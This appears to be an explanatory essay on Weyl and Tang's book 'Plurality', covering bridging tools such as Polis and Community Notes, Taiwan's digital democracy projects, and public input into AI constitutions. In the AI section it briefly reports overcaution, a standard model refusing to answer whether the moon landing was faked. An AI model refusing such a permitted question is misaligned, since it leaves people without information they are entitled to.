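# Plurality (⿻): Audrey Tang and Glen Weyl's case for collaborative technology and its use in AI governance

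## What the book means by plurality

*Plurality: The Future of Collaborative Technology and Democracy* is a 2024 book on how digital technology could help people cooperate across social divisions. Its lead authors are E. Glen Weyl, an American economist, and Audrey Tang, a programmer who became Taiwan's first digital minister. Weyl had earlier written *Radical Markets* (2018) with the law professor Eric Posner, which proposed using tools from economic theory to redesign property and voting. RadicalxChange, the movement that grew out of that book, announced *Plurality* on 20 May 2024 in a notice headed *⿻ 數位 Plurality*.

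Weyl and Tang wrote *Plurality* publicly on GitHub, a site where programmers publish and revise code together. Dozens of other people contributed, according to the project's *Description and Summaries*. On the project page, Weyl and Tang promise to take no royalties, and they publish the text under a CC0 licence, which waives copyright.

### The quarrel between technology and democracy

Weyl and Tang begin, in the chapter *A Widening Gulf*, with an idea from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson that free societies live in a narrow corridor between social collapse and authoritarian rule. They argue that technology now narrows the corridor from both sides. Social media, cryptocurrencies and some other financial technology loosen the ties between people, a threat they call "anti-social". Machine learning and large AI models let governments and small groups of engineers watch and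 steer everyone else, a threat they call "centralizing".

Weyl and Tang argue that democracies have responded to technology with suspicion and too little public spending. Public spending on research has fallen as a share of national income in most rich democracies, while business spending has grown. Governments also neglect digital public services. For example, the social network Mastodon, a non-profit rival to X, had received only a few hundred thousand dollars of public money. Weyl and Tang also cite a 2022 United Nations index of online government that ranks the United Arab Emirates 13th, Kazakhstan 28th and Saudi Arabia 31st, all ahead of Canada and Italy. Their choice of countries is selective, since a dozen countries ranked above the United Arab Emirates, the highest of these autocracies.

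Tang and Weyl say at the outset that they will accept widely felt grievances even where the evidence supports them imperfectly. They do not identify which grievances have weak support, but they qualify several. They concede that researchers dispute social media's role in political polarisation, and a footnote cites work by Levi Boxell, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro that found no link between greater internet use and faster polarisation among American demographic groups. They describe the rise in industrial concentration as less consistent than the rise in firms' mark-ups. Trust in institutions has dropped sharply in the United States, less in Europe, and unevenly elsewhere. A reader can accept that these grievances matter politically and still doubt that technology caused them.

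Weyl and Tang next argue that the path of technology is a choice. They take their names for three options from the computer game *Civilization VI*. Under "Synthetic Technocracy", AI would produce abundance, with a small group in control and a basic income for everyone else. Under "Corporate Libertarianism", cryptography and markets would free individuals from collective rule. Weyl and Tang favour the third option, "Digital Democracy". They blame the first two for half a century of slow growth, noting that American productivity grew about twice as fast in the middle of the twentieth century as it has since. They also cite Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo's finding that new kinds of work used to offset automation but have failed to do so for several decades. Their evidence for the slowdown is stronger than their evidence that the two ideologies caused it. Personal computers, the internet and smartphones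 all spread during the slow decades, and Weyl and Tang themselves say that these inventions fit neither ideology.

### The definition and its three parts

The chapter *What is ⿻?* gives a short definition of plurality as "technology for collaboration across social difference". Weyl and Tang contrast it with what they call monist atomism, the belief that society consists of individuals and one social whole, with no important groups in between. They think technocrats and libertarians share this belief, though technocrats give more authority to the whole and libertarians give more to the individual.

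They then divide the idea into a description, a value and a programme, and link each to a thinker. The description comes from the political philosopher Hannah Arendt, who in *The Human Condition* (1958) made plurality the basic fact of human life. On this view, society consists of overlapping affiliations that form both personal identities and collective organisation. The value comes from the political philosopher Danielle Allen and her ideal of a "connected society", which treats diversity as a fuel that can explode into conflict or drive progress. Tang's programme is for digital technology to build the engines that harness this fuel, as industrial technology did for coal and oil.

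Tang's old job title included the Mandarin word 數位 (*shuwei*), which means "digital" in Taiwan and can also mean "plural" when it refers to people. The book's idea of plurality combines both meanings. The symbol ⿻, a Unicode character of two overlapping squares, represents this idea and can be used as a noun or an adjective.

Vitalik Buterin (2024), in *Plurality philosophy in an incredibly oversized nutshell*, traces the core of the description to an idea that Weyl and Tang take from the sociologist Georg Simmel. In a small village, people work, worship and celebrate with the same neighbours, and the group largely defines them. In a city, a person works with one circle, worships with another and follows a football team with a third. Few others belong to the same combination of circles, so the person feels unique. On this view, individuality is a product of group life, and designers are wrong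 to start by treating people as separate units.

### Neighbouring ideas and two test cases

Value pluralism, a position in ethics, holds that there are several genuine values that can't be ranked on a single scale. A value pluralist may expect the resulting conflicts to be permanent and doubt that technology can do much to ease them. Plurality is closer to political pluralism, which concerns the standing of groups, though Weyl (2022), in *Why I Am a Pluralist*, adds an "epistemic" pluralism, the view that no single rational method can find the best social order. In vote counting, "plurality" means the largest share of votes, even if it is less than half. A candidate can win a plurality with the solid support of only one faction, which is close to the opposite of what Weyl and Tang want.

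Plurality is most easily confused with decentralisation. Weyl separates the two with an example from computer security. Engineers often rate a network by how many of its machines an attacker would have to capture. That number overstates safety if the machines are closely linked, because one virus can take a whole cluster at once. Safety depends on how many independent clusters must fail, and a network with many machines may have few independent clusters.

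A blockchain (a ledger that many computers keep jointly) with a million anonymous users is decentralised, and its users may differ in every way. But the ledger shows only accounts and balances, not whether support for a change comes from many communities or from one. Buterin makes this point about prediction markets, where people bet on future events and a million dollars from one person counts the same as a million dollars from a million unconnected people. He concludes that such markets are open to everyone but not plural in the book's sense. A blockchain whose users vote with their coins has the same fault, though they could fix it by adding rules that favour support from unconnected people. Weyl and Tang do count the community around Ethereum, the blockchain that Buterin co-founded, among their good examples.

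An app that a government issues to every citizen fits monist atomism if each citizen deals only with the ministry, because there is nothing between the individuals and the whole. It would start to become plural if groups of citizens could use it to find one another and settle their differences. Buterin discusses a milder case, a Taiwanese phone app called Message Checker that warns of scams and rumours. Users can switch each filter on or off, so someone who distrusts one can keep the rest, and Buterin calls this the plural feature of the design. But this mainly gives individuals more choice, which a libertarian would also welcome, and it doesn't require groups to work anything out with each other.

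Whether a tool meets the definition depends on how it affects relations between groups, not on how many people use it or who owns it. Most tools will meet it to some degree.

### From description to prescription

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. People's identities come from the many overlapping groups to which they belong.
2. Differences between groups can turn into conflict or into progress.
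3. Societies succeed largely to the extent that they turn difference into progress.
4. Technology has no fixed path, and well-designed digital tools can do much of this work.
5. Democracies should therefore invest in such tools, ahead of AI that replaces people and speculative cryptocurrency.

Weyl and Tang call the second and third steps "normative", but as worded, both are claims about cause and effect that history could support or refute. The word "succeed" introduces a value judgement, which becomes an instruction in the last step. The Hedgehog Review's *Ten Theses on Monism and Pluralism Plus a Quotation* notes that "pluralism" can mean either that people differ in their goals or that it is good that they do. The first step gives no reason to believe that these differences are good.

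Weyl gives the example of Corrado Gini, a statistician who also saw society as made up of groups. Under Mussolini, Gini led the design of a system that replaced Italy's parliament with representation by industry. Weyl distinguishes his own view by adding three commitments: groups should be free to change, answer to their members, and cooperate towards common goals. The argument's moral conclusions depend on these commitments, none of which follows from the fact that groups overlap.

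Weyl supports the third step with reviews of research on diverse teams and a finding by James Evans and collaborators that scientific innovation tends to come from links between previously unconnected fields. This evidence applies only in part to religious or ethnic communities in conflict, because scientists and colleagues have usually already agreed on a task and these communities have not.

Weyl's more exact argument is statistical. If N people vote for or against a proposal independently and at random, most of their votes cancel out, and the typical margin grows only as the square root of N. A bloc of M people who always vote alike moves the total by M, which gives it about the same influence as M² independent voters, so 100 people voting as one match 10,000 who do not coordinate. Weyl takes this from a 1946 paper by Lionel Penrose and adds that if members of a group share the same mistakes,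 their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among strangers. He concludes that a proposal backed by dissimilar groups deserves more credence than one with equal backing from a single group.

This holds when members of a group tend to make the same errors. But when they agree because they know something outsiders do not, the discount throws away that knowledge. Weyl grants that the same mathematics would give better-informed people more weight. He prefers to correct for similarity because he thinks people can agree more easily on who is similar to whom than on who knows best. This is plausible, but he offers no evidence for it.

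### Buterin's review

Much of the published comment on the book is praise. The project collects some of it under *What People Are Saying*, including comments from the computer scientist Jaron Lanier and the economist Jason Furman. Buterin's August 2024 review goes much deeper. He is a friendly reader who invented a method of funding public goods with Weyl and Zoë Hitzig and contributed an example to the book.

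Buterin summarises the book as four things: a political claim about the corridor between conflict and centralisation, a general outlook he calls "the vibe", a family of mathematical mechanisms, and Tang's practical experience in Taiwan. He accepts its central idea of treating connections between people as something to design. He also accepts that plurality goes further than libertarian tolerance, which lets communities live apart in peace. Weyl and Tang want institutions that help communities gain from one another, and they expect each person to belong to several communities at once.

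His own voting proposal illustrates the idea. It gives each pair of voters one divisible vote, and the more issues a pair agrees on, the less of its vote goes to each. In his example, three like-minded people support a measure, and two people who agree on nothing else oppose it. The opposing pair puts its whole vote on that issue, while the three pairs of supporters contribute a total of 11/12 of a vote, so the 3–2 majority loses. Anyone who finds that result unjust disagrees with plurality itself, and better software won't resolve that disagreement.

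Buterin also has doubts about the book's outlook, which he thinks combines claims that can be accepted or rejected separately. For example, someone can want voting rules that give less weight to like-minded blocs and still believe that great works need a single author. He thinks the book describes the gains from combining more perspectives but has no notion of some ideas being better than others. He also considers its goals modest for a technological future. Weyl and Tang hope to raise economic output by 10 per cent and lengthen life by two decades, but Buterin wants far more.

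The most serious doubt is about how to apply the idea. If plurality favours whatever is unlike the dominant powers, it could support billionaires as a counterweight to nation-states that all behave alike, or active states as a counterweight to billionaires who all behave alike. Buterin thinks people will choose according to what they already felt about each. This objection is hard to escape because the definition does not specify which differences matter most. He recommends plurality as a complement to other political views and a source of ideas for mechanisms, which is much less than the rival to technocracy and libertarianism that Weyl and Tang set out to build.

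### The dispute over technocracy

The book's hostility to technocracy already appears in *Why I Am Not A Technocrat* (Weyl, 2019), which defines technocracy as the view that experts trained in formal methods should run most of policy, while the public judges only the final results. Weyl argued that every formal model leaves something out, and that the omissions tend to reflect its builders' narrow experience. If outsiders may object only to results, they can't object until after a disaster. His examples include Soviet famine, the planned city of Brasília, and recent auctions of radio spectrum.

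His proposed remedy was to stop designing only for optimal results. A good system should also have "fidelity", meaning that it captures more of the world than earlier systems did, and "legibility", meaning that people without training can understand and criticise it. These aims tend to conflict, since a more faithful model is usually more complicated.

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander replied in January 2021 with *Contra Weyl On Technocracy* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He argued that Weyl used the word "technocracy" to cover five separate questions, including whether plans come from above or below and whether decisions follow fixed rules or human judgement. He also argued that Weyl's examples did not fit Weyl's own definition, since Robert Moses, who rebuilt much of New York, had no training in planning, and nobody tested Brasília against a control city. Alexander listed expert schemes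 that he thought had turned out well despite popular resistance, such as compulsory vaccination and school desegregation.

His main argument for rigid rules was that they protect against bias. A formula for drawing electoral districts might favour one party slightly, but much less than that party's politicians would if they could draw the districts as they liked, and anyone can inspect the formula. He cited research on diagnosing psychosis in which a statistical rule beat doctors, and usually beat doctors who had the rule to help them.

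In *Weyl Contra Me On Technocracy*, Weyl conceded that he had a limited understanding of the rationalists, the online community around Alexander that he had used as a leading example. He said that he designs mechanisms for a living and had meant the essay partly as self-criticism. He answered that desegregation owed more to decades of activism than to experts, and that Taiwan, with Tang among its leaders, had handled the pandemic best. He also claimed that Tang had spent time among the rationalists in Silicon Valley and left repelled. A rejoinder on Astral Codex Ten, evidently by Alexander, objected that the article Weyl cited contained no such account.

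Other bloggers were divided. Strange Loop Canon's *On Scott contra Weyl* criticized Alexander for bad examples and straw men but agreed that governments need more technocrats. The post *Why Glen Weyl is a technocrat* accused Weyl himself of being a technocrat.

Weyl and Alexander ended up closer in their views than their tone suggests. In his reply, Weyl asks that mechanisms win acceptance through public discussion among people who think differently, and Alexander values formal rules partly because the public can check them. They still disagree on whether informal judgement improves or spoils formal rules. Alexander's medical evidence supports formal rules, though he says he does not know whether it extends to social decisions. Weyl's evidence is Taiwan, a single country whose pandemic record has many possible causes.

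In a 2022 essay, Weyl named legitimacy as perhaps the most serious challenge to plurality, because its mechanisms may be too complicated for the public to understand. A rule that gives less weight to the votes of socially similar people is much harder to explain than one person, one vote. Weyl hopes that experiments and good interfaces will make it easier to understand. Until they do, the rule falls short of the legibility he demanded of technocrats in 2019.

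## How the tools find agreement, and Taiwan's record with them

Polis is open-source software for collecting and sorting the opinions of large groups. Colin Megill, Christopher Small and Michael Bjorkegren started it after the Occupy Wall Street protests and the Arab Spring, and the non-profit Computational Democracy Project develops it. Weyl and Tang treat Polis as a leading example of bridging, or ranking statements by the support they get from people who usually disagree. Most social media feeds instead favour whatever holds users' attention.

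### How Polis works

An organiser sets a topic and writes opening statements. Participants see one statement at a time and choose "agree", "disagree" or "pass". They can add statements of up to 140 characters, but they can't reply to anyone else's. The software then processes the votes with a method its developers, Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, described in *Polis* (2021).

1. Polis puts the votes in a table, or matrix, with a row for each participant and a column for each statement.
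2. Many cells are empty because few people vote on everything. Polis fills each empty cell with the average vote on that statement.
3. With 100 statements, each participant's row is a point in a space of 100 dimensions. Polis reduces these to two with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which people's votes vary most. On the resulting map, people who voted alike are close together.
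4. A clustering method called k-means sorts the people on the map into between two and five groups.
5. For each statement, Polis estimates the share of each group that agrees and multiplies these shares together.

The Computational Democracy Project explains in *Group Informed Consensus* that it designed this score to counter the "tyranny of the majority". Suppose 100 people vote on two statements, and Polis has put 80 of them in group A and 20 in group B.

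| | Group A agrees | Group B agrees | All 100 people | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement X | 90% | 20% | 76% | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 |
| Statement Y | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 |

Y ranks first, although X has more supporters. In practice, Polis adds one to each group's agree votes and two to its total votes, so that a statement without votes starts at one half. This changes X's score to about 0.20 and Y's to about 0.47, but Y still ranks first.

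Group B's 20 members have as much influence on the score as group A's 80, so a small group that unites against a statement can keep it from ranking high. In a binding vote, this would be a minority veto. But Polis only ranks statements, and the people who use the ranking decide how much weight to give it.

The ranking also depends on how the software draws the groups. If it had split the same 100 people into two groups that each gave X 76 per cent support and Y 70 per cent, X would have scored 0.58 and ranked above Y.

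### How far to trust the groups

Gelauff's *It Takes Three to Converse* (2026) analysed 119 Polis conversations and found that the groups Polis identifies are less robust than reports on them suggest. Polis had found exactly two groups in about 75 per cent of the conversations. When Gelauff recalculated the number of groups from the final votes in 112 conversations, it changed in 42 of them, usually to a higher number. Polis starts each calculation from the previous one, so its groups depend partly on the order in which votes arrive. Gelauff does not claim that the recalculated numbers are better, but could not reproduce the published groups from the exported data.

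The clustering step always produces at least two groups, so it will split the public even when the public isn't divided. Grossi (2026), in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, adds that principal component analysis was not designed for binary data such as agree and disagree votes.

Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026), in *The Structure of Bridging*, object to relying on any single division of the public. They also show that multiplying each group's share of support can favour lopsided support. With groups of 70 and 30 people, a statement with 60 supporters scores 0.36 if 60 per cent of each group agrees, but 0.43 if the whole small group agrees and only 30 of the 70 people in the large group do. Blair and colleagues would instead use each of the other statements in turn to divide participants into those who approve of it and those who do not, and then average the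 results. In their tests, this method handled missing votes much better than Polis's did.

Polis also affects the outcome by choosing which statements people see. Under its usual formula, a statement with ten agree votes and no others has 121 times the priority of one with ten disagree votes, other things being equal. A software bug removed this preference between March 2025 and July 2026. Organisers also have influence, because they can reject statements. According to Gelauff's figures, they rejected about 45 per cent of all the statements participants submitted, though the share was much lower in a typical conversation.

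Gelauff found that 82 per cent of Polis statements with at least ten votes drew more agreement than disagreement. A popular statement, especially a vague one, is therefore weak evidence that a conversation has brought opponents together.

### Community Notes

Community Notes, on the social network X, applies bridging to fact-checking. Users write notes that add context to posts they consider misleading, and other users rate the notes. The system was originally called Birdwatch, and Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues described it in *Birdwatch* (2022) while they all worked at Twitter, as X was then called.

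Polis sorts people into groups, but Community Notes places each rater on a continuous scale, which it infers from past ratings. In practice, the scale mostly matches the divide between left and right, as Weyl and Tang note in the chapter *Augmented Deliberation*. The software then predicts how each user u will rate each note n:

r̂ = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

The prediction r̂ is close to 1 if the user will probably find the note helpful and close to 0 if not. The term μ is raters' general tendency to call notes helpful, and iᵤ is how generous this user's ratings are. The terms fᵤ and fₙ are the positions of the user and the note on the scale, and their product raises the prediction when both are on the same side. The remaining term, iₙ, measures how helpful people find the note after allowing for their viewpoints. Twitter showed a note to the public only if iₙ was at least 0.40.

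In a simplified example, μ is 0.2, all raters are equally generous, and left-wing raters are at +1 and right-wing raters at −1. Nine left-wing raters call a note helpful, and one right-wing rater calls it unhelpful. The formula fits these ratings exactly when fₙ is 0.5 and iₙ is 0.3, so the note stays hidden despite 90 per cent approval. Another note, with 80 per cent approval on each side, has an fₙ of 0 and an iₙ of 0.6, so it appears. The real system also penalises large values of iₙ more heavily than large values of fₙ, so it attributes ratings to viewpoint wherever possible.

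Wojcik and colleagues tested the notes in surveys of Twitter users. In December 2021, people who saw notes chosen by the bridging method were 41 per cent less likely to agree with a misleading post than people who saw the post alone. The reduction was 22 per cent for notes chosen by a simple supermajority of raters. In a larger survey in April 2022, the reduction for the bridging method was about 26 per cent. In separate experiments on Twitter itself, users who saw notes were 25 to 34 per cent less likely to like or share the posts.

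These results come from the company's own staff and an early American pilot. They cover only posts that had notes, so they do not show how many misleading posts went without one. Nearly 80 per cent of Democrats found the notes helpful, but only about half of Republicans did. The system also excluded raters who disagreed too often with its provisional verdicts. This rule and related filters removed about half of all raters, which protects against sabotage but can also exclude sincere dissenters.

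Weyl and Tang say a 2023 study by Junsol Kim and colleagues shows that Community Notes encourages people to explore more varied political information than earlier moderation methods did.

### Broad listening

Polis and Community Notes can handle large numbers of people because they limit what each person can say. Weyl and Tang describe a larger goal, "broad listening", which they credit to Andrew Trask. It would reverse broadcasting by letting one person take in the views of many. They expect language models to help by summarising what people write in their own words.

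A passage added after the book's release describes Takahiro Anno's campaign for governor of Tokyo in the summer of 2024. Anno published a manifesto on GitHub, received 104 proposed changes and adopted 85. An AI avatar answered about 7,400 questions from the public. Anno came fifth with 2.3 per cent of the vote. The campaign shows that a candidate with few resources can process many comments, but it does not show that the people who commented were representative of the electorate.

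### Quadratic voting

Quadratic voting records how much a person cares about an option, which a vote on Polis does not. Each voter gets a budget of credits, and casting n votes for one option takes n² credits. A voter with 100 credits can cast ten votes for one project or five votes for each of four. The first vote for a project takes one credit and the tenth takes 19, so concentrating votes on a project makes sense only if the voter cares a great deal about it.

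Taiwan's Presidential Hackathon, a government competition for projects that address public problems, uses quadratic voting to help select its winners. Weyl and Tang like that most voters will probably have supported at least one winner.

The rule is vulnerable to collusion. Suppose Ann cares only about project A, Ben cares only about project B, and each has 100 credits. Acting alone, each can cast ten votes for their own project. If they agree to cast seven votes each for A and seven each for B, each spends 98 credits and each project gets 14 votes.

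False identities are an even greater problem. If one person splits 100 credits evenly across four accounts, each account can cast five votes for the same project, for a total of 20. If each account gets its own 100 credits, the total is 40. Rules that discount like-minded voters, such as Buterin's, could reduce the gain from both tricks.

### From g0v to vTaiwan

Taiwan's use of these tools began with volunteers. Kao Chia-liang and other programmers founded g0v (pronounced "gov-zero") in 2012 because they were unhappy with the quality of government websites. They copied data from sites ending in gov.tw and published their own versions at g0v.tw. In *The Life of a Digital Democracy*, Weyl and Tang report that these versions were often more popular than the originals and that some ministers began to adopt them.

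In March 2014, protesters occupied Taiwan's legislature over a trade agreement with China, in what became known as the Sunflower Movement. Members of g0v broadcast and documented the occupation. Half a million people demonstrated on 30 March, and a week later the Speaker accepted the protesters' demand for a process to review such agreements.

The government then looked for better ways to consult the public. At a g0v hackathon in December 2014, the minister Jaclyn Tsai asked for volunteers to build a platform for national policy discussion, according to Participedia, an online catalogue of public participation projects. The volunteers built vTaiwan, which combines online tools, including Polis, with meetings between citizens, experts and officials. A case passes through four stages: proposal, opinion, reflection and legislation.

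### The Uber consultation

The best-known vTaiwan case is the 2015 debate on whether to legalise Uber. *vTaiwan* (2018), which Tang co-wrote with Hsiao, Lin and colleagues, uses it as the main example. Moats and Tseng later reconstructed the debate day by day in *Sorting a Public?* and counted 1,737 participants, 196 comments and 47,539 votes over about a month. But g0v's *vTaiwan project (info) page* lists more than 4,000 participants.

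The organisers asked whether UberX had to follow the same laws as taxi and car rental companies. A moderator added opening statements, some about identity ("I am a Taxi driver") and others about insurance, tax and pricing. Moats and Tseng point out that the main question invited a yes-or-no answer, which may have encouraged participants to split into two camps from the start.

Polis sorted participants into four groups on the first day of voting, three on the second, and two from the third day on. Polis's developers later described the final two groups as supporters and opponents of Uber. Moats and Tseng found much more overlap than these labels suggest. Many "opponents" liked Uber's low prices and flexible work, and many "supporters" wanted insurance for drivers and passengers and thought Uber should obey local regulations.

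The comments also became more one-sided as the debate went on, with waves of praise for Uber followed by waves of criticism. This change seems to have begun slightly after Polis reduced the number of groups to two. Participants could see the map, so Moats and Tseng suspect that showing people two separate camps hardened the division. They say it is impossible to be sure, because Polis may have detected a split that was already forming. Their own map leaves out negative votes, so it may understate how divided people were.

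The Computational Democracy Project acknowledges a related problem in *Criticisms of the Methodology*. Observers have asked whether Polis is meant to survey opinion or to develop consensus, and the question is harder to answer when people can see results while they vote. The influence of those results on votes would be a source of error in a survey but could be the purpose of a consensus-building exercise.

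After the online vote, vTaiwan held a public meeting with an agenda based on the results. Moats and Tseng report that the consensus entered the legislative process and led the Ministry of Transportation to revise several clauses in the relevant regulations and acts. This is good evidence that the consultation influenced policy, but weaker evidence that Polis found a compromise ordinary negotiation would have missed, since several of the shared demands, including insurance and local taxes, appeared in the moderator's opening statements.

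### How much vTaiwan and Join achieved

Weyl and Tang say that vTaiwan had about 200,000 users at its peak, roughly 1 per cent of the population, and that 80 per cent of its 28 deliberations led to legislative action. According to g0v's page, vTaiwan had handled 26 cases by February 2018, and 80 per cent had led to "some decisive government action". This is a broader category than legislative action, since a ministry can act without changing the law. If both counts define a case the same way, vTaiwan completed only about two more between early 2018 and the book's release in 2024.

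Both counts come from people involved in the project. Nesta, a British innovation foundation, reports some specific results, including a company law bill that parliament passed and the settlement of a dispute between activists over online alcohol sales. These examples support the claim that vTaiwan had real effects but do not confirm the 80 per cent figure.

The figure would be hard to interpret even if it were exact. The German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung points out that the government can refuse to discuss an issue on vTaiwan. If ministers accept only issues on which they already want to act, government action will follow most consultations whether or not the consultations influence it.

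Bertelsmann Stiftung also says that the demanding process favours educated people who are comfortable with technology, and that vTaiwan now deals mainly with digital policy. Because participants choose to take part, the size of a group on Polis does not show how common its views are among the public. The Uber debate's 1,737 participants were a tiny fraction of vTaiwan's reported users.

Weyl and Tang accept several of these criticisms. They say that participation fell after the pandemic interrupted face-to-face meetings, and that vTaiwan suffered because its focus was narrow, it demanded a lot from its volunteers, and the government had no duty to respond. Volunteers have since tried to revive it, partly through work on AI.

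The official platform, Join, is more firmly established in government. Officials must respond to a proposal that gets enough support, though they can still reject it, and each ministry must have participation officers, who handle public dialogue. Join also covers subjects beyond technology, such as when the school day should start. Weyl and Tang report that about half the population has used it at some point and that it averages 11,000 visitors a day. These numbers are impressive for a government website, but they don't measure its influence on policy.

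### What Weyl and Tang concede

Weyl and Tang say that tracing the effects of so many projects is beyond the scope of their book. Instead, they compare Taiwan with other countries on measures such as economic growth, crime and support for democracy. Taiwan does well on most of these measures, but the comparison cannot show how much digital democracy contributed, because Taiwan differs from those countries in other ways too.

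Taiwan's response to Covid-19 is the clearest example. Volunteers led by Howard Wu used open government data to map where masks were in stock, and Taiwan recorded only 12 deaths by April 2021. But Weyl and Tang acknowledge that Taiwan is an island, restricted travel, and had an epidemiologist as vice-president. They also say Taiwan did much worse after mid-2021, when success depended more on vaccines.

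Polarisation is a more direct measure of whether the tools bring opponents together. Taiwan has unusually little hostility between supporters of rival parties, but Weyl and Tang note that some studies found a slight rise in political polarisation after the Sunflower Movement, when these tools spread.

They also discuss the limits of deliberation. Talking takes time, especially between people who are far apart, so urgent decisions need other methods. It is also hard to explain how a conversation turns many contributions into one conclusion, which makes the result harder to accept as legitimate than a vote count. Polis's public code should make its results easier to explain, but Gelauff could not reproduce its groups even with the code and the votes.

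Weyl and Tang warn that a search for consensus can suppress useful conflict. They hope that bridging tools will also help new groups form and start arguments that cut across old divisions. The Uber debate shows the difficulty. Some participants argued that Uber was already breaking the law and that the government should enforce it instead of asking the public. The moderator deleted several of their comments, possibly because they were too long. A shorter version, probably written by the moderator, ended with more negative votes than any other comment. A bridging score would rank that objection near the bottom, even though it raised the fair question of whether to hold the consultation at all.

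## Public input into AI: alignment assemblies and collective constitutions

An alignment assembly is an organised public deliberation on how AI systems should behave or be governed. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a non-profit whose members include Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang, created these assemblies in 2023 to learn how society could shape AI development (*CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI*). *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence* (Andresen, 2023) describes CIP's partnership with OpenAI to pilot them. Weyl and Tang treat CIP as an ally, and Tang is now a senior research fellow there.

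Assemblies described as "democratic" can give participants very different amounts of power. An assembly can gather opinion, much like a careful survey. It can shape a model's training, if the developer turns its conclusions into instructions. It can also bind a developer or a government to carry out its decisions.

### Anthropic's public constitution

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly with Constitutional AI, a method based on a written list of principles, or constitution. A grader model compares two possible answers to a prompt and picks the one that better fits a principle. These choices determine which answers the training rewards. Anthropic's staff had written the principles, and in 2023 the company and the Collective Intelligence Project tested whether the public could supply them.

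*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth et al., 2024) describes the experiment. The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults who resembled the population in age, gender, income and region. Participants used a version of Polis that required them to cast 30 votes before adding a statement. The organisers supplied 21 opening statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's constitution. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 each, although the paper gives an average of 34.

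Only 275 statements remained after moderation. Moderators removed duplicates and nonsense, but also requests that new principles could not satisfy, such as one for the AI to report illegal activity.

Polis sorted the participants into two groups. Huang and colleagues ranked the statements by Polis's bridging score and worked down the list until they had 95 distinct ideas. They chose 95 because Anthropic's existing constitution contained that many, and they wanted to change the training as little as possible. The lowest score they accepted was 0.723, which corresponds to about 85 per cent agreement in each group if both agree equally.

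The researchers then merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". They do not report that participants later voted to approve the final text.

About half of the ideas in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public version put more weight on impartiality and on access for people with disabilities. Anthropic trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. The two models scored within half a percentage point of each other on tests of language understanding and school mathematics, and raters found them about equally helpful. The public model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test, though Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023) calls the difference small.

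Raters also compared the models for harm. Their scores differed by 22 points on the Elo scale used to rank chess players, so one model would win about 53 per cent of direct comparisons. The paper labels this score "harmfulness" in a table and "harmlessness" in the text, so it is unclear which model did better.

On a test of political opinions, the public model's answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less like those of Americans in every political group. Huang and colleagues think this happened because participants had asked for impartiality, so the model more often declined to give an opinion.

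None of these tests measured whether the model obeyed its constitution, though Huang and colleagues give examples suggesting that it did. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the evidence that it was real, while the standard model refused to answer. But Anthropic used the same training prompts for both models, which it says was probably a mistake. Few of those prompts may have applied to some of the public's principles.

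### How much of it reached Claude

In Plurality, Weyl and Tang write that Anthropic used Polis to source the constitution for Claude 3, which it released in March 2024. Their footnote cites only the 2023 experiment, which trained separate research models. Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family* describes a much smaller role for the public. Anthropic had already published most of Claude 3's principles in May 2023, before the experiment. It added one principle from the public process, that Claude should be understanding of and accessible to people with disabilities. Anthropic says this reduced stereotype bias.

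The book's claim is therefore wrong about the constitution as a whole, though the public did influence a model that Anthropic sold. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new 79-page constitution. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an essay in the *California Law Review*, contrasts it with the short list of 2023. ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude* reports that outside experts in fields such as law, psychology and philosophy helped write the new version.

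### OpenAI's grants

In May 2023, OpenAI announced grants for experiments in public decision-making about AI. Nearly 1,000 teams applied, and ten received $100,000 each. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* describes such efforts as complementing government regulation, not replacing it.

One grant went to vTaiwan and Chatham House, a British policy institute, for a project called Bridging the Recursive Public. Maginative's *OpenAI Believes the Public Should Have A Say* reports that the project applied vTaiwan's methods to AI governance. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports that this project and another team found people interested in using AI to improve democracy but cautious about how much power to give AI systems and their developers. This finding is useful, but it doesn't give a model a rule to follow.

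Another team, Collective Dialogues, got closer to usable rules. Every guideline it produced with American participants had more than 72 per cent support among Democrats, independents and Republicans each, even on vaccine information. But a few people in every session thought it was always wrong to stop an AI assistant from answering certain questions, and the majority outvoted them.

OpenAI promised to form a "Collective Alignment" team to build a system for feeding public input into its models, and it did form the team, according to its introduction to a later forum event. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentions pilot studies with about 1,000 people on the Model Spec, the document that sets out how the company wants its models to behave. The clearest result came in August 2025, when OpenAI's *Collective alignment* reported a survey of more than 1,000 people worldwide. They largely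 agreed with the Model Spec, and the company changed parts of it where they did not. These changes are a real result, but a modest one compared with the system OpenAI had promised. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the company says it is still investing in this kind of feedback.

### Taiwan's assembly on scam advertisements

Taiwan's case was more about how online platforms behave than how AI models do. In March 2024, while Tang was digital minister, the government held an online assembly on how to keep information on large platforms trustworthy. A pressing example was fake investment ads that used well-known people's faces.

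The ministry sent text messages to 200,000 randomly chosen phone numbers. It selected about 450 of the people who volunteered by sortition, a lottery designed to make the group resemble the population. They met by video in groups of about ten. An automated moderator, built at Stanford University, managed the order of speakers and encouraged quiet people to talk.

Tang says participants wanted platforms to verify who placed each advertisement and to share liability when people lost money to an unverified one. In July 2024, Taiwan's legislature passed an anti-fraud law that required large platforms to identify advertisers and remove scams, and made them liable for victims' losses if they failed to do so. Tang has since said that scam advertisements fell by more than 90 per cent.

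A fall of that size would be a striking success for the law, but weaker evidence that the assembly helped, because ministers could have proposed identity checks and liability without one. A before-and-after figure also can't show whether the scammers moved to private messages or other channels. The assembly's most plausible contribution was to give legislators evidence that ordinary people would support strict rules for platforms.

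### Whether participants represent the public

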